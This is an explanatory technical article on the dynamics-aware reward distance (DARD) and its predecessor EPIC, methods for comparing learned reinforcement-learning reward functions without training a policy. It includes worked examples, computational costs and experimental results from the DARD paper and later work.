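# Dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD): comparing learned reward functions without training a policy

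## Why compare reward functions directly, and how EPIC does it

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns a task by trial and error, and a reward function scores each step it takes. Programmers can write the reward function by hand for chess, but usually not for driving in traffic or clearing a kitchen table. For tasks like these, they train one on human data and then have to check whether it is right. The dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD) helps them do this by measuring how far apart two reward functions are, on a scale from 0 to 1, without training a program on either. Blake Wulfe, Ashwin Balakrishna, Logan Ellis, Jean Mercat, Rowan McAllister and Adrien Gaidon introduced it in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Balakrishna worked at UC Berkeley and the other five at the Toyota Research Institute.

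Wulfe and colleagues describe two uses for such a distance. One is choosing among algorithms that learn reward functions. Suppose a robotics team has a large set of demonstrations, some of them clumsy, and several algorithms that could learn a reward function from them. Experts have also labelled a small part of the data with rewards by hand, at considerable expense. The team can fit a benchmark reward to the labelled part, measure the distance from each algorithm's reward to the benchmark, and prefer the algorithm with the smallest distance.

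A reward distance is also useful after release. When a company retrains its reward function on new data, it may want to check that the new version hasn't drifted from an older one that has worked well in use. It computes the distance between the two on the old version's validation data. If the distance is large, engineers look at the cases where the two rewards disagree before continuing towards release; otherwise they continue straight away. Retrained rewards are also common in language-model training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, compares the reward model from each round of retraining with a fixed "gold" reward.

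### The usual test and its faults

A state, s, describes the situation at one moment. For a home robot, this includes where the robot is, what it is holding and where the furniture is. An action, a, is what the robot does next, and the environment then moves to the next state, s'. The triple (s, a, s') is a transition, and a reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each transition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the total reward it collects, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At 0.95, the value Wulfe and colleagues used, a reward twenty steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

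A learned reward is typically a neural network. Researchers fit it to people's preferences between pairs of behaviours, to people's numerical ratings of single steps, or to expert demonstrations, by looking for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal. They can't check the network by reading it as they would a formula, so they have to test it.

The usual way to evaluate a learned reward function is to train a policy on it and score the policy's behavior on the ground-truth reward, meaning the reward taken as correct. Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis, Shane Legg, Stuart Russell and Jan Leike named this the "rollout method" in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), the paper that DARD builds on, and raised several objections to it.

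Training policies to compare reward functions is slow. Gleave and colleagues timed it against their direct distance, EPIC, on a toy task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line. A rough version of EPIC compared five reward functions with one another in 17 seconds. From a single training run of about 16 minutes, they estimated that training policies for the same five, with three runs each, would take over four hours. A more precise version of EPIC needed almost two hours, so the time saved depends on the precision required. On harder tasks, training can be infeasible. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) omits it from the evaluation because long tasks with continuous states make training computationally demanding and an optimal policy intractable to derive. It instead compares how two rewards rank whole sequences of behaviour.

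The rollout method can also be dangerous because it requires letting an experimental policy act. Wulfe and colleagues mention driving and healthcare as examples. Off-policy evaluation methods avoid this danger by estimating from old recordings how well a policy would have done. But they still score a policy, and a bad score still has two possible causes, which seems to me the most serious fault of the rollout method.

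If a robot trained on the new reward drops cups, the reward may be wrong, or it may be right and the training may have failed, for example because of a poor learning rate or too few steps. Gleave and colleagues call the second case a false negative. False positives also occur, because a rollout shows only what the reward ranks first in the test environment. In Gleave and colleagues' example, an agent can reach states A, B and C, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The trained agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the same reward leads the agent to C, the state the user likes least.

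### Why subtracting the numbers fails

A simple way to compare two reward functions is to average their squared difference over the same transitions. *A general framework for reward function distances* points out that two rewards with the same optimal policies can be far apart by this measure. For example, multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies each policy's return by ten, so the optimal policies don't change, but the new reward differs from the original by nine times the original. Two rewards can also be close by this measure but have different optimal policies. A reward that is zero everywhere except at a rarely visited goal differs very little, on average, from a reward that is zero everywhere, even though every policy is optimal under the latter.

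Potential shaping is a subtler source of trouble. Designers often add hints to a sparse reward to speed up learning, such as a small bonus for each step towards the goal and a penalty for each step away. Formally, they choose a potential Φ(s), a number for each state, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition. In Gleave and colleagues' conference slides this is "moving reward in time". Along a sequence of T steps the additions cancel in pairs, and what remains of them is

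γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first part approaches zero as the sequence gets longer. The second part depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't affect. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that positive rescaling and potential shaping preserve the optimal policy in any environment. They also proved that any other change to the reward may lead to worse policies, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. Gleave and colleagues therefore treat two rewards as equivalent when rescaling and shaping turn one into the other. (This covers adding a constant c to every reward when γ is below 1, because that is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1).) A useful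 distance has to be zero between equivalent rewards even where their numbers differ, which makes it a pseudometric.

### Removing the shaping

Gleave and colleagues' distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and it has two stages. The first puts each reward into a canonical form, a standard version that is the same however a designer has shaped the reward:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

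Lowercase letters represent the given transition, capitals represent random draws, and E is the average over those draws. S and S' are drawn independently from the same distribution over states, and A is drawn from a distribution over actions. In practice, both distributions come from a dataset of recorded behaviour.

The table shows what each term does and what a shaping potential Φ, with mean m over the state distribution, contributes to it.

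| Term | In words | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | reward for the transition itself | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| + γE[R(s', A, S')] | discounted average reward for leaving the next state | γ²m − γΦ(s') |
| − E[R(s, A, S')] | minus the average reward for leaving the current state | Φ(s) − γm |
| − γE[R(S, A, S')] | minus the discounted average reward over all pairings | γm − γ²m |

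The last column sums to zero. For example, shaping a reward that is zero everywhere with a potential of 10 at s, 20 at s' and 15 on average, with γ at 0.9, gives the step from s to s' a raw reward of 8. The other three terms are −5.85, −3.5 and +1.35, so the total is 0.

In canonical form, the reward for leaving any state averages zero over the same random actions and next states. This removes any bonus a designer attached to the state itself and leaves only how the different ways of leaving it compare. The fourth term is the same for every transition, so it cannot affect a correlation, and Gleave and colleagues drop it when they estimate the distance from samples.

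### Comparing what is left

The second stage evaluates both canonical rewards on a collection of transitions, the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between the two lists of values. The Pearson distance is then

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when the values are perfectly correlated, about 0.707 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated. Positive rescaling and added constants don't change the correlation, so the differences that remain after canonicalization don't affect the distance. The square root makes the distance most sensitive to changes in correlation near 1. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, and a distance of 0.5 to a correlation of 0.5.

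Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two simpler methods that don't use the canonical form, on the toy task with the agent on a line. They measured the distance between a sparse reward for being near the origin and a shaped version of it, which should be zero. EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001. Correlating the total returns of whole episodes gave 0.56, because episodes in this task start at random positions, so the leftover −Φ(s_0) varies between episodes and lowers the correlation. Searching numerically for the equivalent version of one reward that lies nearest to the other took hours and gave 0.58, because the search stopped well short of the right answer.

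EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality, so a learned reward's distance from a benchmark can be used to bound its distance from the true reward. If the benchmark is within 0.05 of the true reward, and the learned reward is 0.10 from the benchmark, then the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true reward. The bound depends on knowing how close the benchmark is to the true reward, which may be hard to establish with few hand-labelled examples.

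### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC's weakness is that it samples S and S' independently. Its first stage pairs a state with a next state drawn from anywhere in the data, whether or not any action leads from one to the other. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 by 10 grid, which has 10,000 pairs of start and end cells. An agent that moves one cell at a time in four directions can make fewer than 400 moves, so with uniform draws, at least 96% of pairings would be impossible. Evaluating the sampled pairings takes up nearly all of EPIC's computation. At the sample sizes Gleave and colleagues used, EPIC needs about a billion reward queries to compare rewards on 32,768 transitions.

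Gleave and colleagues chose independent draws so that the canonical form doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, since a transition that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. In one of their examples, a small grid with a cliff, two rewards have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds, so a rollout could make them look equivalent. Once the agent may slip, only one of the rewards favours a detour away from the edge. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. In a maze task, distances measured in the training maze also predicted how well policies would do after the researchers moved the wall. Two learned rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the ground truth produced policies about as good as the ground truth did, while two at 0.57 and 0.78 produced far worse ones. They also proved a bound on the return lost, which applies to unseen environments.

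Wulfe and colleagues accept part of this reasoning. They write that one could justifiably call two rewards different if they agree on every possible transition but differ on impossible ones. Their objection concerns rewards learned from data. A home robot never teleports across a room, so no training example resembles that transition, and the network's output for it is likely to be arbitrarily wrong. EPIC averages many such outputs into the canonical form of every real transition, and they found that the errors can make it useless for ranking learned rewards. The problem is worse in traffic, where an independent draw moves every vehicle at once.

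The maze test's ground-truth reward ignores the next state, as Wulfe and colleagues note. Rewards learned from it tend to do the same, so impossible next states do little harm in this test. Gleave and colleagues had warned that very broad coverage distributions "waste probability mass on impossible transitions like teleporting", but their advice concerned the transitions on which EPIC finally compares two rewards. Following it does not change the independent draws in EPIC's first stage. DARD changes those draws by taking next states from a model of the environment, but this makes it depend on the dynamics, unlike EPIC.

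## Computing DARD step by step

DARD keeps EPIC's two stages: it transforms each reward so that shaping drops out, then correlates the transformed values over a set of transitions. Only the transformation is new. Wulfe and colleagues define it as

C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

A is a random action, as in EPIC. T is a transition model, which gives the likely next states for a state and an action. S' is a next state the model predicts from s, and S'' is one it predicts from s'.

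In a driving task, s might be the traffic now and s' the traffic a second later. S' then ranges over the situations the car could have been in by then had it steered or braked differently, and S'' over those it could reach a second after s'. Nyanhongo and colleagues show that the formula would give the same result as EPIC's if every state could lead to every other under every action and the draws covered all states equally.

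### Why shaping cancels

Suppose a designer has shaped the reward with a potential Φ. Each term of the formula then picks up an extra amount:

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| + γE[R(s', A, S'')] | γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γΦ(s') |
| − E[R(s, A, S')] | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S')] |
| − γE[R(S', A, S'')] | γE[Φ(S')] − γ²E[Φ(S'')] |

Every quantity in the right-hand column appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the column sums to zero.

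The argument holds even if the transition model is wrong, as long as S' and S'' each follow the same distribution in both terms where they appear. Wulfe and colleagues conclude that even an arbitrarily wrong model can't make two equivalent rewards look different, though it can distort the distance between rewards that aren't equivalent.

### The last term

The last term pairs S' with S'', but the model predicted S'' from s', not from S'. An agent in S' may have no action that leads to S'', in which case the transition is infeasible, meaning that the environment can never produce it. It would seem more natural to let the model predict a true successor of S', say S*, and use that instead. But the last line of the table would then read γE[Φ(S')] − γ²E[Φ(S*)], and the column would no longer sum to zero. It would leave

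γ²(E[Φ(S'')] − E[Φ(S*)]).

This remainder varies between transitions, so it would affect the correlation, and two shaped versions of the same reward would no longer be at distance zero. Reusing S'' is a compromise that lets DARD remove the shaping with only four terms.

To try to avoid this, Nyanhongo and colleagues proposed SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), which replaces the last term with an average over real steps from the whole dataset. That leaves a similar remainder, which they cancel with four more terms. Two of the eight terms still pair states with next states that the model predicted from other states. Nyanhongo and colleagues also describe a longer version that keeps adding corrections. Each round multiplies the remainder by γ, so it shrinks towards zero, but the extra averages soon require a lot of computation. *STARC* (2023), a later paper on reward distances, bases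 one of its theoretical objections to DARD on the infeasible transitions that remain.

These transitions are still much less unrealistic than EPIC's. S' lies one time step after s and S'' lies two, so the transition from S' to S'' covers a single time step. In the driving example, the other cars move roughly as they would in reality, provided they don't react much to the agent's car. Only the agent's car has to move in a way it couldn't, and its motion is usually close to a possible one.

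### A step worked by hand

Wulfe and colleagues illustrate the transformation with a step from 1 to 2 on a continuous line. Replacing the line with whole-numbered cells makes the example small enough to work by hand. The agent can move one cell left, stay, or move one cell right. The random action A is equally likely to be any of these, and γ is 0.5. The original reward is zero everywhere. Shaping it with Φ(x) = x² gives a reward of 0.5y² − x² for a move from x to y. Since this reward consists only of shaping, the transformation should return 0.

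The step from 1 to 2 earns 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1.

From cell 2, the agent can reach cell 1, 2 or 3, earning −3.5, −2 or 0.5 respectively. The average is −1.667, and multiplying by γ gives −0.833.

From cell 1, it can reach 0, 1 or 2, earning −1, −0.5 or 1. The average is −0.167, and subtracting it contributes +0.167.

The last term pairs each cell within reach of 1 with each cell within reach of 2:

| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
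|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 | 0.5 | 2 (infeasible) | 4.5 (infeasible) |
| from 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 3.5 (infeasible) |
| from 2 | −3.5 | −2 | 0.5 |

These nine rewards average 0.667, and multiplying by −γ gives −0.333. The four terms are 1, −0.833, 0.167 and −0.333, which sum to 0 apart from rounding.

If the last term used true successors, the same step would be 0.583 and the step back from 2 to 1 would be −0.917. The reward is zero apart from the shaping, so these differences would be entirely spurious.

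The three infeasible jumps caused no error here because the shaping formula gives them exact values, but a learned reward may not. Suppose a network has learned the shaped reward perfectly, except that its output is 9 too high for the jump from 0 to 3, which was not in its training data. The average of the nine rewards rises by 1, and the transformed reward for the step from 1 to 2 becomes −0.5 instead of 0.

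On a ring of 12 cells with the same three moves, we can count how often each method queries such values. Suppose the reward ignores the action, so a query is feasible whenever the two cells are the same or adjacent. If EPIC draws cells uniformly, only 3 of the 12 possible next cells are reachable in one move, so 75% of its queries are infeasible in every averaged term. DARD makes no infeasible queries in the averages over steps from s and from s'. In its last term, 3 of the 9 pairings are infeasible after a move left or right, and 2 of the 9 after staying. Over the three moves, that is 8 of 27, or about 30%.

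DARD's jumps are also shorter, at most three cells, while EPIC's go right across the ring. A network's errors are likely, though not guaranteed, to be smaller close to its training data. The same error of 9 also affects more steps in EPIC, where it changes the transformed rewards of the five steps that leave or enter cell 0, relative to the rest. In DARD it changes only the transformed reward of the step from cell 1 to cell 2.

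Both methods average over a larger share of infeasible transitions if the reward depends on the action, because the action must also match the move. EPIC's share rises to 11 in 12. DARD's rises to 2 in 3 in the last term and stays at zero in the other two averages.

### Choosing the transitions

The calculation starts with recorded transitions on which to compare the rewards. Wulfe and colleagues used two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal among balls that move at random. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. For each task, they recorded separate data sets for training, validating and comparing the rewards, and computed DARD on 100,000 transitions from the comparison set.

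Each comparison ran once with data from a policy that acts at random and once with data from an expert policy. Random actions cover a wider range of behaviour, including mistakes that a trained policy might make. Expert data help when rewards are rare. In Bouncing Balls, a small random sample may never reach the goal, in which case every ground-truth reward in it is zero and the correlation is undefined.

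A mixture of random and expert data may be safer than either alone. In their maze task, Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the ground truth except near one out-of-the-way spot, where the reward was higher than at the goal. Policies trained on it performed badly, but its EPIC distance from the ground truth was only 0.017 on random data and 0.00005 on expert data, because neither policy visited the spot often enough. On a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.397. The same reasoning applies to DARD, perhaps more strongly, since it averages only over states within a step or two of the recorded ones.

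### Choosing the actions and the model

The next step is to choose which actions to average over. EPIC takes them from the recorded data, but Wulfe and colleagues use an evenly spaced grid covering all the agent's possible actions, because a policy in training may try almost any action and the learned reward will have to score it. In Bouncing Balls, an action is a two-dimensional acceleration, and eight values between −5 and 5 in each dimension give 64 actions. For Reacher, they used 16.

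A grid works for two dimensions but not many more. With eight values per joint, a seven-joint arm would need about two million actions, so one would have to sample actions at random instead.

The transition model then predicts a next state for each action, from both s and s'. A good simulator is the obvious choice if one exists. For Reacher, Wulfe and colleagues used the physics simulator that runs the task. For Bouncing Balls, they assumed that only the agent accelerates and the other balls keep their current velocity. This is slightly wrong because the other balls also accelerate at random, but their accelerations are small and average zero.

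Many real tasks have no simulator, so Wulfe and colleagues also tested DARD-L, a version that uses a learned model. They trained small neural networks on data from a random policy to predict how the state changes in one step. For Bouncing Balls, the network predicts each ball's movement separately, which makes the problem easier to learn. DARD needs only one-step predictions, so errors don't build up as they would over a long simulated sequence. A video on the project page overlays the Reacher network's predictions on the true next states, and the two nearly coincide except in some fast movements.

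One predicted next state per action is enough when the transition model is deterministic, as all the models in the DARD paper were. If the same action can lead to very different outcomes, computing the average requires several sampled next states per action.

A transition model doesn't help if you can't query the reward function at the states it predicts. Nyanhongo and colleagues study this case, in which rewards are known only for recorded transitions. They take S' and S'' from the recorded successors of s and s', but the data rarely contain the transitions from S' to S'' that the last term requires. Without those rewards, some of the shaping remains. In the line example, leaving out the last term gives 0.333 instead of 0.

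### Averaging and correlating

Let u_1 to u_N be the actions in the grid. Write x'_i for the state that the model predicts from s under action u_i, and x''_k for the one it predicts from s' under u_k. With one next state per action, the transformed reward is approximately

R(s, a, s') + (γ/N) Σ_k R(s', u_k, x''_k) − (1/N) Σ_i R(s, u_i, x'_i) − (γ/N²) Σ_i Σ_k R(x'_i, u_k, x''_k).

With a fixed grid and a deterministic model, the next states are the same everywhere they appear in this formula, so shaping cancels exactly, even if the grid is coarse. A finer grid makes the averages more representative of what the agent can do.

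Repeating the calculation for every transition and both rewards gives two lists of 100,000 numbers. The DARD distance is the Pearson distance between these lists. Since the Pearson distance is a pseudometric, the DARD distance is too, so it satisfies the triangle inequality that makes benchmark rewards useful with EPIC. The inequality holds only between distances computed on the same transitions, with the same actions and the same model. A team that changes its simulator mid-project would have to recompute its earlier distances before combining them with new ones.

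### What it costs

The double sum in the last term accounts for most of the computation. With N_V transitions, N_A actions and N_T next states per action, it requires O(N_V·N_A²·N_T²) reward queries, so doubling the number of actions makes the calculation take about four times as long. The table gives the settings that Wulfe and colleagues used and the resulting number of queries for each reward function.

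| | Bouncing Balls | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions (N_V) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Actions (N_A) | 64 | 16 |
| Next states per action (N_T) | 1 | 1 |
| Model predictions | 12.8 million | 3.2 million |
| Last-term reward queries | about 410 million | about 26 million |

The model predictions don't depend on the reward, so a team comparing ten rewards can compute them once and reuse them. Reusing them helps most when each prediction requires running a simulator. Wulfe and colleagues ran the Reacher simulator in parallel on eight processor cores, and ran the simpler Bouncing Balls model on a graphics processor.

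DARD's last term depends on s and s', so it must be recalculated for each transition, whereas EPIC's is the same for all of them. With 32,768 draws per average, as in EPIC, and 32,768 transitions, DARD would need about 35 trillion queries. DARD can use only 64 draws per average because they have to cover only what the agent can do next, while EPIC's have to cover every state in the data. At the published settings, DARD needed far fewer queries than EPIC in Bouncing Balls, although it used about three times as many transitions.

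Wulfe and colleagues mention that sampling pairs of S' and S'', rather than averaging over all of them, would reduce computation further. If each predicted state appears in exactly one pair, each transition needs 64 queries instead of 4,096, and the shaping still cancels exactly. However, sampling adds noise. In the line example, using three pairs instead of nine would either omit the faulty jump from 0 to 3 or triple its weight.

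## How well DARD predicted behaviour, and where it failed

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD against the rollout method, which they hoped to replace. They trained a policy on each of several rewards and compared the policy's ground-truth return with the reward's distance from the ground truth. If DARD predicts behaviour, rewards further from the ground truth should produce policies with lower returns.

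### Two tasks and six rewards

In Bouncing Balls, the agent receives a positive ground-truth reward when it comes close enough to the goal. The agent and the goal then move to new random positions. This repeats for 400 steps, so the return depends on how many goals the agent reaches. In Reacher, the arm earns a similar bonus at the target and loses reward for being far from it and for large actions.

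Wulfe and colleagues compared six rewards in each task:

- Ground truth.
- Shaped: the ground truth plus a potential based on the distance to the goal.
- Feasible-only: the shaped reward on every possible transition, and random noise on impossible ones.
- Regression: a network that learned to reproduce the shaped reward on recorded transitions.
- Shuffled regression: the same kind of network, but its training data paired states with actions and next states from elsewhere in the data, as EPIC does.
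- Preference: a network that learned from comparisons between pairs of short clips, 25 steps long in Bouncing Balls and 15 in Reacher. A program picked the better clip by its ground-truth return, so no people took part.

They ran the procedure five times, with new data, networks and policies each time. The table gives the average distance from the ground truth on random-action data, and the average return.

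| Reward | Bouncing Balls: EPIC | DARD | Return | Reacher: EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasible-only | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preference | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

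A baseline that correlated the raw rewards without removing the shaping gave a distance of 0.642 between the shaped reward and the ground truth in Bouncing Balls, although the two are equivalent.

### Results in Bouncing Balls

The policy trained on the regression reward returned 12.0, as much as the policy trained on the shaped reward that the regression network copies. DARD puts the regression reward 0.028 from the ground truth, a correlation of about 0.998. EPIC puts it at 0.690, a correlation of about 0.05, which wrongly suggests that the network learned almost nothing.

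Results for two of the other rewards confirm that impossible transitions cause EPIC's errors. The feasible-only reward is perfect on every step the agent can take, yet EPIC gives it a distance of 0.642, the same as the baseline that leaves the shaping in. This is probably because the noise on impossible transitions averages out to about zero, so EPIC's correction terms are close to zero and the shaping stays. The shuffled regression network's training data included impossible pairings, and EPIC gives it a distance of only 0.014.

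Training on shuffled data would therefore make EPIC work, but it is rarely possible. Wulfe and colleagues could do it because they had a formula for scoring impossible transitions. If the scores come from people rating traffic scenes, they can't sensibly rate one in which every car has jumped to a new place.

Bouncing Balls is also close to a worst case for EPIC. The network's inputs included squared differences between the balls' positions in s and s', which are small in a real step but very large when every ball jumps to an arbitrary position. Wulfe and colleagues chose these inputs because they are vulnerable to out-of-distribution errors. EPIC's error was much milder in Reacher, where the network received the plain state, action and next state. There, EPIC gave the regression reward a distance of 0.182, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.93.

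The policy trained on the ground-truth reward had a return of only 9.6, less than the policy trained on the preference reward. The ground truth rarely gives a reward, so it is harder to learn from than the shaped reward. A reward distance doesn't measure how easy a reward is to learn from, so it is fairest to compare the learned rewards with the shaped reward, whose policy had a return of 12.0.

### Results in Reacher

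The most informative comparison in Reacher is between the regression and preference rewards, because their policies performed so differently. The policy trained on the regression reward returned 82.3, while the one trained on the preference reward returned 32.8. DARD correctly gives the regression reward the smaller distance (0.050, against 0.064 for the preference reward), but EPIC gives it the larger one (0.182 against 0.165).

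EPIC's reversal may be due to chance. The standard errors of its two distances are 0.011 and 0.004. If we treat them as independent, the difference of 0.017 is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. On expert data, the difference shrinks to 0.005, with a standard error of 0.008. EPIC failed to distinguish a good reward from a bad one, but these results are weak evidence that it would reliably rank the bad one as better. DARD's difference is 0.014 on random data, nearly five standard errors from zero, and 0.067 on expert data, about 3.6 standard errors from zero.

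The two DARD distances differ only slightly, corresponding to correlations of 0.995 and 0.992, yet the preference policy's return was 60% lower. In Bouncing Balls, the preference reward was further from the ground truth, at 0.110 compared with 0.064, but its policy's return was only 10% lower than that of the shaped reward's policy. The order of DARD distances within a task was therefore informative, but their size didn't consistently predict the loss of return across tasks.

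Some of the preference policy's low score could also come from failed training, which the rollout method can't rule out.

The evidence comes from only two simulated tasks, with three learned rewards in each. Because the regression and shuffled regression policies did about equally well in both tasks, the only clear test of ranking in each is whether DARD places the preference reward further from the ground truth than the regression rewards, and it did so in both.

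### 128 random rewards

To test a wider range of rewards, Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 for Reacher by randomly weighting the three parts of the ground truth. The weights on the distance and action penalties ranged from 0 to 1, and the weight on the goal bonus from −1 to 1. They trained a policy on each reward and plotted the policy's return against the reward's DARD distance from the ground truth. Smaller distances generally went with higher returns, on both random and expert data.

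Much of this pattern comes from the sign of the goal weight. About half the rewards penalise reaching the target, and their policies learned to stay away from it. Telling these apart from the others is much easier than ranking two learned rewards that both nearly match the ground truth. The 128 rewards are exact formulas, which give sensible values even for impossible transitions, so the experiment doesn't test the advantage DARD should have over EPIC. That advantage may be slight for exact rewards. In a later test on small random environments, *STARC* reports almost the same correlation with lost return for DARD (0.782) as for EPIC (0.778).

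A few rewards broke the pattern, with a small DARD distance but a low return. Most of these combined a large goal bonus with a weak distance penalty, which gives the arm little guidance until it happens to reach the target. Wulfe and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that policies trained on such rewards do reach a high return if they train for longer, so the low returns here were due to too little training rather than an error in DARD.

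Other learned rewards had a large distance on random data but a high return. They gave a large goal bonus and almost no penalty for large actions. Their policies swung the arm to the target as fast as possible, which incurred a heavy penalty under the true reward for a few steps, and then stayed nearly still and collected the bonus. Random data contain many large actions, so the missing penalty adds a lot to the distance. These outliers don't appear on expert data because the expert mostly makes small movements near the target.

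### Point Maze: when neighbouring steps earn the same

DARD's clearest failure was in Point Maze, where Gleave and colleagues had found that EPIC predicts returns well. On random data, DARD put a regression reward 0.195 from the ground truth, while EPIC put it at 0.015. On expert data, DARD's distance was 0.480 and EPIC's was 0.034.

A simple reward shows why this happens. Suppose the reward for any step from s is −d(s), where d(s) is the distance from s to the goal. Substituting this into the two transformations gives

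DARD: γ(E[d(S')] − d(s'))

EPIC: γ(E[d(S)] − d(s'))

DARD's value is proportional to how much closer to the goal this step ends than the average step from s, while EPIC's is proportional to how much closer it ends than the average state in the data. If the time steps are short, every step from s ends in nearly the same place, so DARD's values are all close to zero and small errors in the network can outweigh them.

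Let v be the standard deviation of the true transformed values and e that of the network's errors. If the errors are independent of the true values, the correlation is

ρ = 1/√(1 + (e/v)²).

Suppose e is 0.005 for both methods. If EPIC's values vary across the whole maze and its v is 0.3, EPIC's distance is 0.008. If DARD's values vary only within a single step's reach and its v is 0.01, DARD's distance is 0.23. Making the steps five times as long would raise DARD's v to 0.05 and lower its distance to 0.05.

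Wulfe and colleagues tested their explanation by making the time step five times longer. DARD's distance fell to 0.016 on random data and 0.048 on expert data, much closer to EPIC's 0.006 and 0.025. DARD's good results in Reacher come from a task they had adapted to suit it for the same reason. They lengthened Reacher's steps from 2 simulator ticks to 5 and added the goal bonus so that neighbouring transitions would earn clearly different rewards.

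The distance of 0.195 may have been partly justified. The policy trained on the regression reward returned −8.02, noticeably worse than the −4.73 of the policy trained on the ground truth. Gleave and colleagues had found almost no difference (−5.47 against −5.19), but Wulfe and colleagues could not exactly reproduce Gleave and colleagues' returns. Still, the worst rewards in the original experiments led to returns of about −27 to −31, so −8.02 is a mild loss by comparison, and a distance of 0.480 overstates it.

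A DARD distance far above EPIC's suggests this problem. A more direct check is to compare the spread of the transformed values for the ground truth or benchmark with the network's typical error on validation data. If the spread isn't clearly larger than the error, DARD is mostly measuring noise.

### Coverage and sample size

DARD only queries states close to the recorded ones, so its values depend heavily on the data. In Reacher, the regression reward is 0.050 from the ground truth on random data and 0.184 on expert data. In Bouncing Balls, the distance falls from 0.028 on random data to 0.013 on expert data. DARD ranked the learned rewards in the same order on both kinds of data in both tasks, but distances from different datasets can't be compared. DARD is worth computing on at least two datasets that cover different behaviour. If the order of the rewards changes between them, the transitions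 responsible are worth examining.

Wulfe and colleagues also measured how much the distances vary from sample to sample. They drew 100 samples of each size from a larger pool and computed a 95% confidence interval for the mean distance. DARD and EPIC had intervals of similar width when the ground truth was compared with noisy copies of itself. For the regression reward, DARD's intervals were much narrower, because EPIC evaluates the network on inputs where its output is erratic. EPIC had the narrower intervals for the shuffled regression reward, because that network gives reliable values for EPIC's artificial pairings, which then act as extra data.

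These intervals describe the mean of 100 samples, but a team will usually have only one, and the standard deviation of its distance is about two and a half times the width of the interval. A narrow interval also shows only that the estimate is repeatable. In Point Maze, for example, more data would give a more precise estimate of a distance that is mostly noise.

Small samples distort DARD's results more when rewards are known only for recorded transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid version of Bouncing Balls by comparing a reward with a shaped copy of itself, so the true distance was zero. They sampled the two rewards from separate runs of a random policy, using 1 to 2,000 episodes, and averaged the distance over 200 trials. With few episodes, DARD gave distances above zero, which shrank as the episodes covered more of the possible transitions. DARD generally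 did better than EPIC but worse than SRRD, the researchers' own method.

### Errors in the transition model

A faulty transition model can't separate equivalent rewards, but if two rewards differ somewhere, it can mislead in either direction.

If the transition model predicts a state that the agent can't reach, DARD may report a difference between two learned rewards that agree on everything that can happen, because the rewards may give unrelated values in that state. Engineers who look up the transitions with the largest disagreement should be able to spot this, because the predicted states will look wrong.

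False agreement is more dangerous, because a small distance gives no one a reason to examine the rewards further. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a transition model learned from driving data, which might never predict a collision because collisions are rare in the data. Two rewards that differ only in how they score collisions could then appear equivalent, even if one ignores collisions.

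Later research on world models, which are large learned transition models that often predict video, suggests that this worry is realistic. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the drivers who record the data usually resolve a conflict before it becomes a crash, so a model learns what follows a dangerous moment mostly from cases that ended well. The existing models it tested were poor at predicting how collisions unfold. Robot models have a similar bias. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot tried and failed to lift a milk carton, but the video model Wan2.2 showed the robot lifting it cleanly, even though the instruction described a failed attempt. The paper links this to training data in which most attempts succeed. DARD's one-step predictions are easier than predicting a whole video, but a model trained on the same kind of data also has few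 failures to learn from.

If the comparison data include collisions, the two rewards will differ on those transitions whatever the model predicts, because the first term of DARD's formula is the reward for the recorded transition. But a few collisions in a large dataset may barely change the distance. Suppose two transformed rewards are identical except that one subtracts a collision penalty of ten times the standard deviation of the other reward's values, and that collisions are unrelated to those values. If 1 transition in 10,000 is a collision, the DARD distance is only 0.05, the same as for the successful regression reward in Reacher. If 1 in 100 is a collision, the distance is 0.38.

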